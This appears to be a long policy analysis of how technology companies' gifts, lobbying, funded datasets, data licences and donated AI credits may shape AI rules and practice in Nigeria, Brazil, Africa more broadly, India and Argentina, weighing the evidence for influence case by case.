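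Counting company employees may also miss the more important connection. Data Science Nigeria, the nonprofit that received Google.org's 2.8 billion naira grant, has nine entries, more than any company, although its founder Olubayo Adekanmbi appears twice. FMCIDE thanks the organisation by name in the August 2024 draft. NCAIR (2026), a review of the strategy's first two years for which Adekanmbi led the content, reports that the organisation has also worked with Microsoft on AI governance training for Nigeria's data protection authority. If company money did influence the strategy, a grantee this close to the drafting is a more likely channel than two Google employees in a crowded workshop. But this is only a possibility, because the organisation has plenty of expertise and opinions of its own, and an investigator would still need to check which grants came before the drafting.

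The best evidence of influence is in the draft's introduction, which cites *AI Sprinters*, a Google report for developing countries, and repeats its four recommendations: 100% adoption of cloud-first policies, national AI skills initiatives, modern national data systems and "AI-enabling regulation". FMCIDE writes that these considerations "guide the Nigerian AI strategy". The draft also cites *AI in Action*, a paper by Google executives, without naming the company in the text, so a search for "Google" would miss it.

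The draft's list of actions follows Google's advice much less closely. It promises support for AI hardware and software, "with a preference for domestically produced solutions", and aims to reduce dependence on "virtual AI environments", which presumably means rented cloud computing. Both aims are hard to reconcile with a 100% cloud-first policy. The skills programme does match Google's advice, but Nigeria launched its plan to train three million technical workers in November 2023, before *AI Sprinters* appeared. The drafters also relied heavily on other sources. They called a Boston Consulting Group model "an exceptional starting point" and devoted a subsection to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework.

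The bibliography records that the drafters consulted *AI Sprinters* on 13 June 2024, eight weeks after the workshop closed. Most of the other references carry that date or the day before, so the date may only show when somebody tidied the list. Even so, nothing in the bibliography suggests that Google's staff brought the report to the workshop. Anyone could download it, and a ministry that had never received a gift from Google could have cited it in the same way.

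### What changed between the draft and the final text

Three later accounts describe the main provisions of the September 2025 text. Chukwuyere Izuogu, a lawyer, reviews its treatment of personal data (Izuogu (2026), in *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy*). The OECD's policy database summarises the whole document in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, place it among Nigeria's other laws and policies. On the four subjects where a technology supplier has most at stake, the comparison looks like this:

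| Subject | August 2024 draft | September 2025 text, from the later accounts | Published company positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for AI errors | No rule; proposes a regulator and legal reform | Keeps the proposed regulator and adds no liability rule that the accounts mention | Google wants "AI-enabling" regulation |
| Data localisation | No rule; relies on the data protection act | Leaves cross-border transfers unspecified | Google wants cloud-first policies |
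| Openness | An initiative to open public data | The accounts do not discuss open data | Google wants modern data systems; Meta argued in 2024 for open AI models |
| Procurement | A preference for supporting domestic technology, but no purchasing rule | Purchasing approval comes from separate guidelines | Google wants 100% cloud-first adoption |

The strategy's silence on liability and localisation suits foreign suppliers, and is also common in first national strategies, which tend to promise institutions and leave the hard rules to later laws. A deleted clause would be stronger evidence of company influence, but the August draft has no liability clause to delete. If a company persuaded the drafters to leave one out, it did so between the workshop and August. The records to request are therefore the notes of the workshop's eight working groups, especially the groups on policy and governance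 and on safety and regulation.

Any changes made after August could have come from several sources. According to the OECD's summary, FMCIDE took public comments and held expert reviews until January 2025. Izuogu, who is listed as a contributor, still criticised the result, arguing that the strategy endorses the principles of the data protection act without explaining what they require of a company that trains or runs an AI system.

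Microsoft's published position shows why dates need checking. In June 2026, Nonye Ujam, its director of government affairs for West Africa, urged Nigeria to move beyond writing AI policies and deploy the technology, according to The Nigerian Observer's *Microsoft Tasks Nigeria to Move Beyond AI Policies* (2026). Ujam is also a listed contributor to the strategy, but she gave the speech nine months after the strategy was published. The speech therefore shows what Microsoft wants now but cannot show what she asked for during the drafting.

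The evidence on Nigeria therefore shows presence for all five companies. For Google it also shows contribution and, in the August draft, uptake, because the ministry adopted the company's four recommendations by name. The uptake probably carried over to the final text, whose bibliography largely keeps the draft's order and numbering, but an auditor should check that the sentence about Google survived. Nobody has shown an effect or traced the uptake to a gift, since the ministry used a public report.

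### A later policy that seems to follow Google's advice

In August 2026 Nigeria adopted a cloud policy that requires federal bodies to design new systems for the cloud first and lets commercial data leave the country freely. *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Templars, notes that the policy replaces one from 2019. The government was therefore promoting cloud computing years before Google published *AI Sprinters*, so the new rules may not be an effect of that publication.

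The details do not consistently favour foreign companies either. Federal purchasing will go through Galaxy Backbone, a state-owned company, and tax incentives depend on building infrastructure in Nigeria. Once the president approves that part of the policy, classified data must stay in the country under encryption keys that the government controls. But these limits depend on the type of data, not the supplier's nationality, so a foreign company may be able to host even sensitive government work. To show that Google changed the policy, a researcher would have to find a provision that was missing in 2019, that Google had asked for, and that officials would not have chosen anyway.

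Some Nigerian legislators want to go in the opposite direction. The Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill would make foreign digital companies store and process Nigerian users' data in Nigeria. Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* reports that companies that train AI on Nigerian data would also have to pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into a national AI fund and do at least 30% of the related research in the country. The bill may fail, but its existence suggests that company money has not settled the debate.

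Nigeria held a launch for its National AI Strategy in Lagos in April 2025 (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*) and published the text that September. In March 2026 the minister, Bosun Tijani, still expected to take it to the National Assembly for final approval within a week or two, according to The Unknown Nigeria Blog (2026). Buza and Taha, whose information runs to July 2026, describe the strategy as non-binding and do not mention a vote. Nigeria also had no dedicated AI law at that point. Whatever the companies contributed went into a plan that nobody can yet enforce in court.

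### Brazil's AI bill and direct lobbying

In Brazil, lobbying is a better-documented way for companies to influence rules than philanthropy. The country's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, sorts AI systems by risk and places extra duties on high-risk ones. Shortly before the Senate voted in December 2024, Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, narrowed the high-risk category by removing the systems that online platforms use to recommend and distribute content. The change suited Meta, Google and TikTok, whose businesses depend on such systems.

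These companies had the people to argue for it. The Brazilian newsroom Núcleo searched LinkedIn for government-relations staff and found 75 at 15 technology companies. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) reports that two in three had previously worked in government. Meta employed at least 19, and Google 13, including YouTube. The real numbers are probably higher, since the search missed anyone without an active profile and left out trade associations.

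*The block party* is mainly about a different bill, the "Fake News Bill" of 2020, which would have given platforms new responsibilities. Google hired former president Michel Temer to argue against it and linked to its own objections from its home page. Meta bought full-page newspaper advertisements. In 2024 the president of the lower house declared the bill dead. The nearly 3,000 lobbying actions in the wider *Invisible Hand* investigation span several countries and subjects, so the total is not a count of meetings about Brazil's AI bill. A researcher counting those meetings should start with the diaries of Gomes and the other senators on the committee.

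Claims that lobbying changed a rule deserve the same scrutiny as claims that a gift did. The staff numbers show that the companies were present, and the narrower high-risk category matches what they wanted. But opposition senators also wanted the change, and many had fought platform regulation for their own political reasons. Heavy lobbying can also fail. Companies opposed strict rules on personal data in the 2010s, but Brazil still passed its data protection law in 2018.

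It can be hard to prove that a gift contributed to a rule change, even when everybody suspects it did. Rafael Zanatta of the nonprofit Data Privacy Brasil told Núcleo that lobbyists sometimes draft text that a legislator's aide then presents. The person named on an amendment may therefore not have written it.

The Senate approved the AI bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. The deputies can restore the old category or narrow it further, and any changes go back to the Senate. Anyone who cites the Senate's list of high-risk systems should check it against the Chamber's latest text.

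### Ruling out lobbying and other explanations

Suppose Google.org had given a Brazilian university a million dollars for AI policy research in 2023. An investigator could point to the grant, the university's advice to the Senate and the weakened high-risk category, and conclude that the grant had caused the change. Those facts might all be correct and the conclusion still wrong, because Google's lobbyists would have pressed for the same change without the grant. The mistake matters because a stricter gift policy at the university would not affect the lobbying, whereas public diaries and a register of lobbyists might have exposed it.

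Companies that lobbied without giving are a useful comparison. If they got the same result as companies that did both, the gift probably added little. In Nigeria, Huawei and Amazon come close to being companies that only lobbied, but they may have given in ways other than sponsoring the workshop, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Gifts and lobbying can also work together. A company that has paid for a ministry's training course may find it easier to get a meeting with the minister, where its lobbyist can make the company's case. Evidence of this would be an invitation that mentions the gift, or a pattern in which sponsors get meetings that similar non-sponsors request but do not get.

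Investment and diplomacy need the same check. One person involved in the talks over the Fake News Bill told Núcleo that data-centre construction was "on the table" and described a clear exchange. The source is anonymous, but a promised data centre is worth far more to a government than most grants. In July 2024, Nigeria's government adopted a joint statement with the US Department of Commerce that covered AI and easier data flows. FMCIDE's draft followed a month later and contained no localisation rule. The statement may not have influenced the draft, but an investigator who attributes that omission to Google's sponsorship has to explain why diplomacy was not enough to produce it.

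It helps to put each grant, meeting, investment announcement, diplomatic agreement and draft on one dated timeline. In Nigeria's timeline, the largest gap is the four months between the workshop and the August draft. FMCIDE could fill much of it by publishing the working groups' notes, the supporters' contributions and the comments it received.

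## Funded datasets: who owns, licenses and uses the data

Funders' influence is easier to check in a dataset than in a national strategy, because most of the rules for a dataset are in its consent form and licence. Anyone who has to accept, refuse or audit funding for a dataset should find out who collected the data, what the speakers or patients agreed to, who holds title, what licence applies, who can afford to use the result, and who can withdraw it. It helps to ask in that order, because a university cannot license a recording it does not own, and it should not own one on terms the speaker never accepted.

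### Checking WAXAL

Google's WAXAL speech dataset covers 27 African languages, and African organisations did the collecting. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *WAXAL*, report that Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and three other partners led the work between January 2021 and March 2024, with technical support from Google. The money came from Google too, according to The Citizen's *Say what?*

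At least 5,021 people recorded over 14,100 hours of audio for speech recognition by describing pictures in their own languages, which produces more natural speech than reading from a script. WAXAL also includes about 247 hours of studio recordings by 103 voice actors, for making synthetic voices. These figures change between releases, so citations should specify the version. The Citizen reported 1,250 hours of transcribed speech at launch, Siyavora and Diack (2026) gave 1,846 in *WAXAL*, a Google blog post about the dataset, and the current transcribed total is 2,340. The studio total rose from 20 hours to 565, then fell to 247.

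All the speakers and voice actors gave informed consent to a "research release under a permissive license". But WAXAL's licence, the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), lets anyone copy, change and sell the material, for research or any other purpose, if they credit the source. A voice actor who thought she was agreeing to research may be surprised to hear a bank using a copy of her voice. Diack and colleagues acknowledge that there may be unforeseen risks but believe the technology's benefits outweigh them. They may be right, but each voice actor should have had the chance to judge that for herself. An auditor should read the consent form in the language she signed it in to check whether it gave her that chance.

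The partners kept full ownership of what they collected. This is better for them than giving ownership to the funder, because they can still license the same recordings to someone else on other terms. However, they cannot revoke the open licence. The main download page is in Google's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which gives Google considerable control over which version people find.

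The licence is free, but using the data costs money. The speech-recognition files take up 1.7 terabytes, which would take about eight days to download at 20 megabits per second. About five-sixths of the audio has no transcript, so it is mainly useful to teams that can pay transcribers or train a large model on raw sound. A small laboratory can use the transcribed part. Diack and colleagues needed at most 1,500 training steps to adapt Meta's speech model MMS to one language, though they ran them on expensive Nvidia chips.

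Withdrawing consent is especially difficult with open datasets. Privacy laws in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa let people withdraw consent, but CC BY 4.0 is irrevocable, and a university that deletes a recording cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded or remove it from the models they have trained. WAXAL labels each recording with a speaker number, so a partner could remove one person's voice from the next release if it had kept a secure list matching numbers to names. An honest consent form gives the release date and explains that withdrawal is fully effective only before then.

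### Other funded programmes

The Masakhane African Languages Hub passes its funders' money on to others. It belongs to Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages. In January 2026 the hub invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages. Google.org gave it a $3 million grant, and TechAfrica News (2026) also lists as supporters the Gates Foundation and two public bodies, Britain's foreign office and Canada's International Development Research Centre. Having four funders should make it easier for the hub to disagree with one of them.

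The Gates Foundation has also committed $4,998,785 over 40 months to the Masakhane Research Foundation in Kenya. The Gates Foundation's grants database entry, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), lists the purpose as developing language models and tools, so an auditor should check whether the grant funds datasets before counting it as dataset money.

The hub is also a partner in LINGUA Africa, with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* names 26 winning projects, which cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. According to iAfrica, a project applying AI to a sector such as health could get up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits. If the headline of Tech Economy's *Microsoft partners launch 1 million LINGUA Africa open call initiative* gives the whole budget in dollars, the average is about $38,000 per project,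 so few can have received the maximum in cash.

Twenty-one of the 26 winners are based in Africa, and the other five are in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, was stricter. Its *Natural Language Processing RFP 2024* (2024) required grantees to have their headquarters in the country or region where they would collect the data. The grantee's location matters because the grantee often ends up owning the dataset. If the grantee is abroad, a speaker with a complaint may have to pursue it there.

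Several LINGUA projects deal with medical speech. Makerere, for example, is building a maternal and child health dataset in five languages. If any of these projects record real consultations, they need a stricter standard of consent than WAXAL did. A patient who describes her symptoms is disclosing health data, and she may worry that refusing to be recorded will affect her care. Someone other than her nurse should ask for permission, preferably after the appointment. Recording actors in staged consultations avoids most of the problem, though the speech is somewhat less realistic.

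In India, Google funds Project Vaani, which the Indian Institute of Science runs with ARTPARK, a research nonprofit the institute helped found. The project collects speech by district rather than from a list of languages, so it can pick up languages such a list would miss. The aim is to collect more than 150,000 hours from about a million people. The first phase produced roughly 14,000 hours in 58 languages from 80,000 people in 80 districts. Vaani also prompts speakers with pictures and licenses its data under CC BY 4.0, but its organisers planned from the start to release the data through Bhashini, the government's language platform. Indian users therefore have a public source for the data that does not depend on Google.

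| Programme | Size | Who pays | Ownership and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAXAL | 27 languages, over 14,100 hours | Google | Partners own the data; CC BY 4.0 |
| Masakhane hub's 2026 call | 50 languages | Google.org, Gates Foundation, British and Canadian public bodies | Check the award agreement |
| LINGUA Africa | 26 projects, over 50 languages | Microsoft, Gates Foundation, Google.org | Strong emphasis on open datasets; check the award agreement |
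| Project Vaani, first phase | 58 languages, about 14,000 hours | Google | Indian Institute of Science leads; CC BY 4.0 |

### How a funder's licence becomes regional practice

A funder can require an open licence with one sentence in a grant agreement. The researchers then have to write a consent form that permits open release and get their ethics committee to approve it. They start from the same form for the next project because it has already been approved. Students learn this routine, and developers come to expect data they can download without asking permission. After a few years, a laboratory may choose an open licence even when its funder has no preference.

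Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, thinks funders have enormous power over these choices. Tarkowski (2026) writes in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* that funders in Africa typically require CC0, which owners use to give up all their rights, even the right to credit. The requirement is not universal, since WAXAL and Vaani both use CC BY. Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call*, which is separate from the African call, required applicants to commit to "fully open licensed datasets".

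Many researchers would probably have chosen open licences even if funders had not required them. Masakhane developed around sharing, and *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) lists three Masakhane projects that used CC BY 4.0 and one that used a version with a share-alike condition, which obliges users to release their own adaptations under the same terms. But Okorie also found at a workshop that many language researchers used open licences without fully understanding them. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team in Namibia that collected over 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga but did not release them, because it could find no licence that would benefit the people who had created the data. This case suggests that a funder's requirement does override some people's preferences.

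### Who gains from open data

The best argument for open release is that people other than the funder use the data. *WaxalNet* (2026) describes speech-recognition work on 19 African languages by researchers from LyngualLabs and CMU Africa, who used WAXAL and computing power from LyngualLabs and another company. WAXAL's own partners have also gone beyond the original plan. Siyavora and Diack credit them with a 5,000-hour corpus of five Ghanaian languages and the first open dataset of Akan speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy and stammering. None of these teams had to negotiate a contract to use WAXAL, which is a great help to laboratories without a lawyer.

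Open release also helps languages that companies have neglected. Before training on WAXAL, OpenAI's speech model Whisper was almost useless on the dataset's languages. Its average word error rate was 123%, meaning it made more mistakes than there were words to transcribe. Training cut the rate to 51%, which is still too high for a clinic. The same training also produced usable settings for Meta's MMS model in Dagbani and Ikposo, for which Meta had released none. Google paid for the data that improved these two rivals' models, and because the release was open, it could not have stopped them from using it.

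Critics accept that everyone may use the data but object that only some can profit from it. A company with its own chips, engineers and customers can turn an open corpus into a product while a local start-up is still applying for a grant. Tarkowski argues that the company may then keep the start-up out of the market. Neither CC BY nor CC0 requires the company to pay the speakers, though CC BY requires it to credit them.

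Okorie and Omino illustrate this with a story about invented researchers, which draws on years of conversations with people in the field. African researchers create a 20-language corpus, and their funder applies CC0 to it. A global company then uses the corpus to build a translation tool and charges more for it than the contributors' own schools can pay. The story explains the fear well but cannot show how often such things happen. The outcome also depends on the price. If the company had given the tool away, the schools would have gained and the start-ups would have been worse off.

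The choice is therefore partly between Africans who want to use speech technology soon and those who want to build and sell it. An open licence favours the users, as long as some company finds their language worth serving.

### NOODL and Esethu

Two groups of African researchers have written licences that set different terms for different users. Okorie and Melissa Omino, of Strathmore University in Kenya, developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in 2024. The Mozilla Foundation and Meta funded the work, though the licence could later cost Meta money.

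NOODL's terms depend on the user's country. People in developing countries (any the World Bank does not class as high-income) get a free, irrevocable licence to use, change and share the data. They must credit the provider and release any adapted dataset under NOODL or a similar licence. CIPIT, the Strathmore centre that helped to write the licence, says in its summary, *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, that they must also check where a recipient is before sending the data to a high-income country.

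Users in high-income countries have the same duties and must also provide a benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider decides what the benefit is, which could be money, computing, training or a share in the research. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but can get it back by fixing the breach within 30 days.

Sources disagree about what the clause on commercial use allows. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries can sell products only outside those countries, and CIPIT agrees, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. Under the drafters' reading, a Kenyan firm could sell a Dholuo voice service in London but not in Kisumu, where people speak Dholuo, which is a strange result for a licence meant to help local firms. A company should get the provider's interpretation in writing before it builds anything.

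Lelapa AI, a South African research company, and its partners drew on NOODL for the Esethu licence but divided users differently. Under Esethu, anyone in any country may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes, on share-alike terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the data partner waives for African entities. A business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. Under this definition, a foreign company's Nairobi subsidiary might qualify for the waiver, while a start-up in Bangladesh would have to pay for commercial use.

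The Esethu agreement requires all commercial income to fund new datasets in isiXhosa or another African language that the parties choose. Speakers benefit through paid recording work, but those who made the original recordings receive no royalty. Under NOODL, the benefit goes to the dataset's provider, which raises the question of who can represent a language's speakers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in work that included a study of African language researchers, described communities' interests in shared data as "often conflicting". A university that negotiates for five million people should at least publish what it asked for and how it spent the proceeds.

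### Adoption and enforcement

Hardly anyone has used these licences so far. According to a report by Tarkowski, commissioned by Mozilla, NOODL covered one dataset in April 2026, the DhoNam corpus of Dholuo speech. Lilian Wanzare led the project at Maseno University in Kenya, and the people who created the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Wanzare also works on African Next Voices, a speech project that gets most of its money from the Gates Foundation and some from Meta, according to Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025). So the same researchers may release one dataset on terms set by a funder and another on terms chosen by their own community.

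Esethu's example is a 10-hour isiXhosa dataset with eight speakers. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could help it grow to 893 hours within a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of the original cost and rises by 20% each quarter. Over four quarters that comes to:

3 × 1% × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 16% of the original cost

At the original price per hour, 16% would buy about 1.6 hours of new speech. Reaching 893 hours would require far higher fees or far cheaper recording. Reinvesting the fees is still sensible, but a community should not budget on this projection.

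In 2004 Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the CC licences, offered a licence that gave free use only in developing countries. ScanCode LicenseDB still hosts the text as *Developing Nations 2.0*. Creative Commons retired the licence in 2007, partly because few people used it, which sets a discouraging precedent. Attitudes have changed since then, and Creative Commons now describes "a strong appetite" for open discussion of these questions, including discussion of NOODL and Esethu.

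Restrictions can reduce use even among people who are willing to comply. A developer who wants ten languages may have to read ten licences and negotiate several benefits. Share-alike terms can also clash. A team that merged the Dholuo and isiXhosa corpora would have trouble releasing the result, because each licence requires the merged dataset to carry its own terms or very similar ones. Tarkowski notes that NOODL's benefit requirement leaves out China's AI companies, because the World Bank did not class China as high-income. If China is reclassified, the licence allows five years to adjust.

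Enforcing the terms is harder still, because a provider cannot easily tell from a finished model whether it was trained on a particular set of recordings. Okorie and Omino concede that licensors may be unable to trace people who break the terms. Copyright law may not help either. Japan and Singapore allow a good deal of AI training without the owner's permission, and anyone who doesn't need permission can ignore the conditions attached to it.

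If a dataset provider asks users to register and accept a contract before they download, it knows who has the data, can tell them when a speaker withdraws, and can sue for breach of contract where copyright does not apply. A company could still get a copy from someone else, but large companies have lawyers who check where training data came from, and many would rather pay a clear fee than face a dispute.

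### One corpus under two licences

Suppose a Kenyan university records and transcribes 1,000 hours of Dholuo for $100,000. A start-up in Kisumu wants to use the recordings to build a telephone booking service for local clinics, another Kenyan university wants to use them to study dialects, and a large Californian company wants to use them to add Dholuo to its voice assistant. The figures are invented.

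Under CC BY, all three download the corpus on the day it comes out, crediting the university that made the recordings but paying it nothing. The start-up trains its model and begins selling to clinics. The second university corrects some transcripts and shares them with a colleague in Germany. Six months later, the Californian company launches a free Dholuo assistant. This helps Dholuo speakers, but it could put the start-up out of business if the assistant can also book appointments.

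Under NOODL, the start-up still pays nothing, but the drafters read the licence as barring it from selling to Kenyan clinics, its whole market. The second university can go ahead with its study but must share its corrected transcripts on the same terms. Its German colleague must agree on a benefit before using them, though a promise to work together might be enough.

The Californian company must also provide a benefit first. A payment of $20,000 would buy another 200 hours of speech at the original cost. The provider cannot ask for much more than $100,000, because the company could commission its own recordings for that amount. The company may also decide that Dholuo is not worth the trouble. If only one company in four would pay the $20,000, the expected income is $5,000, enough for 50 more hours. In the other three cases, Dholuo speakers have to wait longer for an assistant.

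The Esethu licence would suit this start-up better than NOODL. The start-up would have to sign a commercial agreement but would pay no fee, and it could sell to clinics in its own country. The Kenyan university and the German researcher could use the data free for research. The Californian company would still have to pay for the data, and could still decide not to license it.

The university recording the speech has to choose a license before it signs the grant agreement, because a clause requiring open release would rule out both NOODL and Esethu. It also needs to choose before the first recording, so that it can tell speakers who will be allowed to sell the recordings.

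## Donated platforms and model credits: dependence and the cost after the gift

A university that has downloaded an open dataset can keep using it after the funder loses interest. Model credits, however, give access to a model hosted on the company's computers, and that access ends when nobody pays. A ministry that accepts credits needs to know how much its staff will rely on the model when the credits run out, and how much it will then cost to keep using it or to stop. The ministry is locked in if leaving would cost so much that it would stay even when a better option exists.

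### How free software sets practice

Training often brings a product into an institution. In October 2025 the University of Lagos hosted the first OpenAI Academy in Africa. OpenAI had already run free academies elsewhere, according to Innovation Village. Investors King (2025) described the Lagos academy as a training and research centre that would offer certificates and research grants. The University of Lagos' *Scripting Africa’s AI Future* describes a two-day event for about 120 people, so how much of the larger plan exists still needs to be checked.

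University lecturers taught machine learning and AI ethics, which apply to any company's models. OpenAI's Africa lead, Emmanuel Lubanzadio, then showed participants how to use ChatGPT for research, writing and data analysis. He and one of the organisers also used the event to launch ChatGPT Go, a subscription that cost Nigerians 7,000 naira a month. The cheapest paid plan had previously cost 31,500 naira. People who learn to analyse data in ChatGPT will probably keep using it at work, and at that price some will pay for it themselves.

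Default settings matter because most people never change them. The university reports that Lubanzadio told participants OpenAI does not train its models on personal user data, but OpenAI's policy at the time allowed training on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opted out. Business accounts were excluded unless they opted in. A lecturer who pasted student essays into a personal account may have unknowingly allowed OpenAI to train on the students' work.

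Free components can also send data to places a ministry never intended. Argentina's education ministry owned and ran the learning site Educ.ar during the pandemic, but Human Rights Watch (2022) found that the site sent children's data to Google and Meta through the companies' advertising trackers. It also found that the tracking followed children around the internet outside school hours.

File formats matter most when an institution tries to leave a donated platform. Almost any word processor can open a lesson plan saved as an ordinary document. A chatbot that a ministry has built in a supplier's product is harder to move, because instructions tuned to one model may work badly with another. If the supplier has adapted a hosted model to the country's treatment guidelines, the ministry usually cannot download the adapted version.

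A supplier's terms of use can fill gaps in local law. In 2025 OpenAI allowed children to use ChatGPT from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, while Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be at least 18. In a country with no age rule for chatbots, whether a school lets 15-year-olds use one could depend on which company donated it. Neither company set its limit with that school in mind, and either can change it.

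### The current programmes

The largest of these programmes is the four-year, $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation. The two announced it on 14 May 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation Launch $200 Million Partnership for AI* (2026). Anthropic provides engineers' time and credits for its Claude models, while the foundation provides grant money, programme design and field expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*.

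Neither Anthropic nor The Next Web reports how the 200 million dollars is split between the two partners. The programmes will share 12.5 million dollars a year in cash if three-quarters of the total is credits and staff time, and 37.5 million if only a quarter is. Some of that cash will go to American schools and job seekers.

Health in low- and middle-income countries gets the largest share. Researchers will use Claude to screen possible vaccines and drugs, starting with those for polio, the cancer-causing virus HPV and preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. Anthropic will also link Claude to the malaria and tuberculosis forecasts of the foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, so that non-modellers can use them. In sub-Saharan Africa and India, the partners are creating apps to teach basic reading and arithmetic.

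Some of this work should outlast the credits. The partners promise public crop datasets and benchmarks, and The Next Web reports that they will also release data to improve how AI handles African languages, which Anthropic's competitors could use. Users could more easily lose access to improvements to Claude itself, because only Anthropic and companies that resell its models can provide them.

The planned "connectors", which give Claude direct access to other platforms, would tie the ministry to one supplier if a health database were connected only to Claude. That risk is much smaller if the partners use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections that Anthropic published in 2024 and that OpenAI and Google have since adopted.

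OpenAI has a smaller agreement with the same foundation. In January 2026 the two committed 50 million dollars in funding, technology and technical support to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their communities by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). The programme starts in Rwanda and will expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). Its tools should help health workers navigate complex guidelines and spend less time on paperwork.

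The total comes to 50,000 dollars per clinic, but OpenAI does not say how much of that is cash. It says it will judge the programme by what improves care for patients and health workers, but the only numerical target in its announcement is the number of clinics. A health ministry should also ask for a measure of care and a plan for 2029.

The newest scheme is for teachers in Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. Kinoti announced it on 4 November 2026, so it is too early to know whether pupils are learning more. Google and its partners will provide training along with the tools, which run on Gemma models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes these as lightweight and built from the same technology as the company's Gemini models. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that Gemma models had been downloaded more than a billion times by August 2026. One developer can account for many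 downloads, but the models are used widely enough that a school system could find people to maintain them.

Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa’s AI Moment*, which cites both the Lagos academy and Horizon 1000, argues that there is little evidence of long-term benefits from technology companies' programmes in Africa, and that free computing and training do not make up for lobbying against regulation. The lobbying is a good reason to keep these gifts away from the people who write the rules, but a weaker reason to refuse a tool that has been shown to help nurses.

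### Hosted models and open weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Vota (2026) makes the political case for such models in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, arguing that an African health worker should have AI on her own handset that "a directive in Washington" cannot turn off. The commercial case is that a company hosting a model can raise the price, retire the version a ministry has tested or leave the country, but none of this affects a copy the ministry has already downloaded.

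Open weights also make it easier for a ministry that dislikes one company's price to switch to another without changing models, because several companies can host the same model. With a closed model, the ministry can at best choose between the developer and a few licensed resellers.

A ministry that runs a model itself needs hardware and people who can keep the system secure, and it has to decide when to replace the model with a newer one. A model small enough to run on a phone will also be weaker than the best hosted ones. That may not matter for marking spelling exercises, but it could matter a great deal when a nurse asks about a rare drug interaction.

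Schools in the Gemma scheme should also check the software around the model and the licence. If the lesson-planning app is closed, its owner can withdraw it and leave the school with a free model that no teacher knows how to use. If the tools send each question to Google's cloud, pupils' data leaves the school just as it would with a closed model. Google's 2024 terms for the first Gemma models prohibited certain uses and let Google restrict use that broke the terms, so a school should find out which version it has and which terms apply.

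### Free Basics in India

In India, a free internet service provoked a rule against it. Facebook launched Internet.org in February 2015 with the mobile operator Reliance Communications, and later renamed it Free Basics. It let people visit selected websites without paying for data. Facebook set the technical conditions for websites to join and routed the traffic through its servers. Critics objected that poor Indians would get a small internet of Facebook's choosing. Facebook replied that this was better than no internet, and that many users would soon move on to paid internet access.

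In December 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India asked the public whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different content. Facebook prompted its users to send the regulator a ready-made message in support of Free Basics. Well over a million did, but the regulator complained that the messages did not answer its questions. On 8 February 2016 it banned pricing data by content, and Facebook closed Free Basics in India within days.

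Facebook was only partly responsible for the new rule, which applied to every operator. The argument had started earlier, with plans by the Indian operator Airtel, but Facebook's campaign turned a technical consultation into a national dispute about who should run the internet. The regulator also acted a year after the launch, before most of the country relied on the service. A ban would have been much harder if clinics and schools had been using it every day.

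### The pregnancy predictor in Salta

A donated or subsidised platform can also do harm while it is running. In 2017 the government of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, announced an agreement with Microsoft's Argentine subsidiary to apply AI to its most urgent problems, including teenage pregnancy, according to Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda (2023). In April 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the technology could identify five or six years ahead, by name and address, which girls were "86 per cent predestined" to become pregnant.

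According to a World Wide Web Foundation report cited in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023), Microsoft supplied the basic technology and the data sat on a server outside Argentina. A Microsoft developer wrote the only known description of the model. El Cronista reported that he used Azure Machine Learning and SQL Server 2016, both Microsoft products.

It is less clear that the predictor was a gift. A Microsoft philanthropic grant for its Azure cloud paid for a related system, which Microsoft developed with CONIN, a child nutrition charity whose founder campaigned against abortion. Hagerty and colleagues could not establish whether that system was directly connected to the predictor.

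The data came from a survey of poor neighbourhoods in the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017. *What Artificial Intelligence is hiding* (Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider, 2023) reports that the survey covered just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, and that surveyors obtained consent for minors from the head of the household. A girl could therefore end up on a government list of likely mothers because her father had answered the survey. Nobody collected the same data on boys.

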